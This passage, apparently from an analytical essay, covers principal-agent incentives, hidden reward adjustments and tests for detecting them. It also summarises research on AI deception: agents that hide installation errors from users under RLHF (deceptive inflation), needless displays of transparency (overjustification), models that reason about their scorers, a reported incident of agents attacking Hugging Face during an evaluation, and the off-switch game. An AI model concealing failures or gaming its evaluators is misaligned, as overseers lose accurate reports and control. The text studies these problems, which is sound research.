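The first line uses the true probabilities because it is what the principal will actually pay on average, while the constraint uses the agent's probabilities because it concerns what the agent will choose. Wu's program is the special case in which the two sets of probabilities are equal. The agent can stop at any step, at no cost and for no payment, so the program needs no separate participation constraint.

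The principal can take advantage of the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a job costs the agent 0.3 and has an ordinary result 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. If the agent doesn't do the job, neither result occurs. The agent wrongly believes the rare result occurs 40% of the time.

| | Agent knows the odds | Agent overrates the rare result |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for the ordinary result | 0.30 | 0 |
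| Promised for the rare result | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Average payment the agent expects | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average payment the principal makes | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Agent's true average gain | 0 | −0.225 |

The promised payments in the second column add up to more, but the principal pays a quarter as much. The agent accepts because it expects to break even, but it loses 0.225 on average. The participation condition ensures only that the agent does not expect to lose, given its own beliefs.

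Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated environments with five states, three actions and three steps. Rewards and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, payments could not exceed 2, and the results are averages over 20 trials. With mismatched models rather than shared ones, the principal promised more in total but paid less and ended up better off. The agent earned less than it expected. The researchers attribute the larger promises to compensating for the mismatch. The promises may also be larger because the linear program puts large payments on moves the agent overrates. The researchers measure promises by adding up every entry in the payment table, including entries for moves that hardly ever happen.

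A wrong belief does not always help the principal. If the agent in Ivanov's one-step example believed that working succeeded only half the time, the principal would have to offer 2 for a success. It would then pay 1.8 on average for a result worth 1.4, so it would do better to let the agent coast. With five possible next states, the principal has more chances to find a move that the agent overrates, but it must know about the agent's error to exploit it.

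To find out what the agent believes, the principal starts with a list of candidate models, all equally likely. In each episode it draws one at random according to its current probabilities, offers the contract that would be best if that model were the agent's, and watches the response. It then updates the probability of each candidate $m$:

$$P_{t+1}(m) \;\propto\; P_t(m) \prod_{h} \hat\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h, m)$$

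The last factor is the probability that an agent with model $m$ would have taken the action it took at step $h$. The state changes give no evidence about the agent's beliefs, because they follow the true probabilities whatever the agent believes. In the job example, a payment of 0.8 for the rare result attracts an agent that puts its chance at 40% but not one that puts it at 10%, so a single response is enough to distinguish them. A payment of 0.4 whichever result occurs would attract both agents, so their responses would not distinguish them.

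The learning experiments again used five states and three actions, with 200 episodes and 20 trials. Each of five lists held 300 candidate models, half of them random. Most of the others resembled the agent's model in the first list and the true probabilities in the last, while the lists in between had mixtures of the two. With three steps per episode, the principal's probabilities settled on the agent's actual model for every list. With one step per episode, they sometimes remained spread over several models because the agent seldom or never visited some states and actions.

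In a third test, the agent's model was missing from the lists. The agent's actions could then contradict every candidate, so Yılmaz and colleagues allowed for some randomness in the predicted choices. The principal no longer settled on one model, but it lost less when the list contained models close to the agent's. Small errors in the estimated probabilities sometimes led to large losses, much as a payment of 0.99 did in the one-step example. The method has no theoretical guarantee yet.

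The agent in these experiments never revises its model. An agent that tracked how often each result occurred would notice that the rare result, and the payment for it, came up less often than it expected. The principal could also correct the error by giving the agent the true probabilities, but in the job example this would raise the principal's average payment from 0.075 to 0.30. The principal therefore has a financial reason to withhold the probabilities, even though its payment rule is open.

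### What openness costs

Announced and hidden adjustments make different demands on the two parties.

| | Hidden adjustment | Announced payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal needs | Control over the reward signal | A rule the agent will believe, and the means to pay |
| Agent needs | Only to learn from its rewards | To understand the rule and plan around it |
| Available changes | Increases and cuts | Increases only, under limited liability |
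| Who bears the agent's loss | Usually the agent | The principal, if the agent judges the odds correctly |
| Main risk | The agent finds out | A small error in the payment changes the agent's choice |

For the phone that gets 0.8 from channel A and 0.4 from channel B, secret cuts to A's reward totalled about 75 over 10,000 slots. An announced bonus would have to cover the difference of 0.4 in every slot, or about 4,000 in total. That is still less than the 5,800 for secretly raising B to 1, because a phone that trusts the announcement does not need to learn about the bonus from experience. With an announced fine for using A, the station would pay nothing and a phone that planned ahead would never incur the fine, but limited liability rules this out. Even without that rule, the phone would get only 0.4 per slot and might switch to another network.

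Moving phone 1 from A to B lowers its reward by 0.2 per slot and raises the cell's by 0.2. The cell's gain made up for a hidden cut within three slots, because the phone bore the lasting loss. An open bonus that compensated the phone would use up the cell's whole gain, so the station would have no reason to offer it if a unit of payment counts as much as a unit of the cell's reward. If the agent understands the contract correctly, the principal can profit only from changes that raise the system's reward by more than they lower the agent's.

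## Agents that notice the adjustment and principals that miss something

Yang and colleagues assume that the agent treats every adjusted reward as the environment's own and that the principal sees everything relevant. An agent that notices the adjustments may not respond as the principal expects, and a principal that misses something relevant may teach the wrong behaviour.

### How a learner could notice

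The assumption is plausible for phones, because a phone with a fixed protocol uses each reward to update its estimates and has no procedure for checking where the reward came from. Limiting adjusted rewards to values the environment could have produced makes each one believable, but a learner that keeps records can still find the sequence suspicious.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a bandit learner a test for this, based on a method for checking rainfall records. If nobody interferes, all the rewards from one arm come from the same distribution, so the arm's average should settle down. After $n$ rewards from an arm, the learner puts an interval of $\pm\beta(n)$ around the average, where

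$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 K n^2}{3\delta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of arms, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\delta$ is the risk of a false alarm that the learner accepts. The learner raises an alarm when the intervals it has recorded for an arm at different times share no common point. Without interference, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta$.

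Suppose a phone with two channels has used channel A ten times, with an average reward of 0.8. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.94. The station then starts replacing A's rewards with 0. After the fifth replacement, the average is 0.53 and the new interval ends at 0.65, just below the start of the earlier one, so the phone raises the alarm. If the station had instead subtracted 0.5 from A's reward from the first use, every average would be 0.5 lower, and the intervals would overlap just as they would without the adjustment.

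Wang and colleagues prove that successfully steering a UCB1 learner risks detection, and that the risk is high if the first arm the learner tries gives much more reward than the target arm. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually detected an established steering method. Their proof covers rewards without fixed limits, so it does not show how often the test would detect steering by a station whose rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

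A principal that already knows the target can most easily make consistent adjustments from the start. One that still has to find the target will probably change its adjustments later. In the 10-agent example of Teaching-After-Learning, each agent could receive 1,702 rewards of 1 from every arm before the zeros began. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a standard value for rewards between 0 and 1, the test would raise the alarm after about 300 zeros from a losing arm. A UCB1 agent that gets 0.5 from the winning arm would otherwise pull each losing arm about 2,090 more times, so it would notice the change early in the teaching phase. On a real radio channel, the alarm would be weaker evidence of adjustment because channel quality also changes when people move about.

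The teaching MDP remains valid if the agent only detects the adjustment, because the MDP lets the agent's next action depend on its history in any way, including through a test for adjusted rewards. A principal could also learn that sudden changes work badly. The MDP fails if the agent knows something that is not in its history. For example, sellers on a platform may compare their bonuses or read about how the platform sets them. They can then change their strategy whenever the platform changes its teaching policy, so the platform no longer has a fixed environment to learn.

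### Models that reason about how they are scored

An AI model that reasons in language can use more information than a list of rewards. It may have read how developers train and test such models, and it can look for signs of a test in the task itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. This judgement about motive is tentative because METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

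The finding still gives some reason to doubt that a capable model will take its rewards at face value, but it does not show a model noticing a reward adjustment. A model can recognise a test from the wording of a task without being able to tell that somebody has lowered the reward for one action. In training, a language model usually does not receive its reward as an input. The reward changes the model's weights, so the model has no record of its rewards to use in the test that Wang and colleagues propose. It would have to infer from the tasks what its trainers were rewarding.

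A model that behaves well only where it predicts it will be scored may therefore be a greater risk to a principal. The principal would see the model respond to the adjustments and overestimate how much it had taught the model.

### What looks good to a principal with a partial view

Suppose a station can measure only half the phones in its cell. Channel A gives every phone 0.5, while channel B gives 0.7 to the phones that the station can measure and 0.2 to the rest. B averages 0.45 across all phones, less than A, but the station measures 0.7 and so teaches phones to use B. More measurements from the same phones would only increase its confidence in that estimate. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the principal would still learn to teach well, but it would be maximizing the average over the phones it can measure instead of the average over all of them.

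The problem is worse when the agent can influence what the principal sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Human evaluators compare pairs of behaviours, a program infers from their choices how much they value each one, and the agent learns from the inferred rewards. The evaluators act as the principal because they influence the agent only through its rewards. But here the agent sees the full state and the evaluators see only part of it.

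Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of a sequence of states $s$, and $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator gives each sequence $s'$ that could explain the observation a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ and judges by the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\bigl(s' \mid O(s)\bigr)\, G(s')$$

If the training method assumes that the evaluator sees everything, the agent learns to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. The evaluator overestimates a sequence when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$ and underestimates it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower.

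Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can be worse than the truly best one. Under *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the policy by more on average and also gives it a higher score. Under *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but the policy earns less true reward. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They assume that each state always produces the same observation, and prove that the learned policy shows at least one of these failures if it is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator.

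In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The total reward is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the installation fails. The agent can also suppress the error messages, but a hidden failure gives −5 because the user dislikes concealment. The user sees only the log, which mentions only the drivers after a hidden failure, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

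If the user thinks these two explanations are equally likely, she values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure is worth −4 to her, so hiding the error makes a failure look better by 2 although it is worse by 1. The table shows the averages when half of all attempts succeed.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the user |
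|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries to install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore leads the agent to hide errors. This is a case of deceptive inflation, although the agent need not intend to deceive. Training would favour visible errors only if the user were more than 5/6 sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

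A suspicious user causes a different problem, called overjustification. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1. But a user who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. The user values an open attempt at −2.5, its true average, and a hidden one at −2.9. The agent therefore learns to make an open attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

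Trainers can correct for the evaluator's partial view if they know what she sees and how she interprets it. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, the correction led to the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Trainers therefore cannot work out separate values for the two kinds of success from the user's feedback, and some training runs could still reward suppression highly.

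### Leaving the decision to the better-informed party

When two parties see different things, they can let one of them decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues work out when this doesn't reduce their payoff. In the paper's model, an AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether the action goes ahead. The assistant and the person receive the same payoff, and each makes a private observation.

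If two parties share a goal and one knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make the decisions alone without any loss, because the other has no information that could improve them. This holds even if neither knows the full state. In Yang's model, the principal sees everything the agent sees and also sees the system-level reward. If the two shared a goal and the principal could veto actions, the agent could always wait for the principal's decision. Phone 1 and its station have different goals, so the result does not show that the phone should defer.

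The argument fails when each side knows something the other does not. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has written code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

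| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs code for version 1.0 at once and waits only with code for version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, partly because the person can now infer from the wait which code it is. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case herself, and the average would rise to 2.

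Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she knows only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full version number, always waiting would give an average of 7/6, but the assistant can get 4/3 by running one type of code without asking.

In the CUDA example too, the agent and the user each know something the other doesn't if the agent does not know what the user wants. The agent knows whether the installation failed, and the user knows how much a hidden failure bothers her. Under the theorem, neither of them then has sole power. The theorem also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, that there is only one decision, and that asking her has no downside.

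### Hiding the adjustment from a person

Phone owners and sellers on a platform have interests, even though a phone itself does not. In the two-channel example, secret cuts that cost the station about 75 reduce the phone's reward by roughly 4,000 over 10,000 slots.

Hidden adjustments can be defended, because people can reasonably accept a system without knowing every rule in it. A network has to divide its capacity somehow, and no phone owner has a special claim to the best channel. Someone who loses speed today may gain it tomorrow, when the station steers other phones away. A platform may also have good reason to keep the details of its bonuses secret, because sellers who know the exact rule can exploit it.

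But a seller who does not know about an adjustment cannot object to it or leave because of it. She may also rely on her bonuses to make decisions the platform never considered, such as how much stock to order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their problem resembles a reward attack, but stress that their principal does not know the best action in advance. Not knowing the best action makes the principal's task harder, but it does not give the person who bears the loss any more say in the adjustment.

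Concealment is also worse when the principal changes only the report. A platform that pays a smaller bonus tells the seller nothing false, because she knows what she received, even if she doesn't know why. But a station that reports poor quality on a good channel gives false information, which will mislead anyone who relies on the phone's records.

The model requires only that the learning program have no information about the adjustments, so its owner could still be told. A station could tell phone owners that it alters quality reports to balance the network, and phones with fixed protocols would respond exactly as before, so keeping this secret from the owners is hard to justify. Disclosure would probably change the behaviour of a seller who makes her own decisions, but the platform could still explain why it varies bonuses and within what limits, without announcing each change. If even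 that would make sellers leave, the platform should offer them better terms, for example through an open contract.
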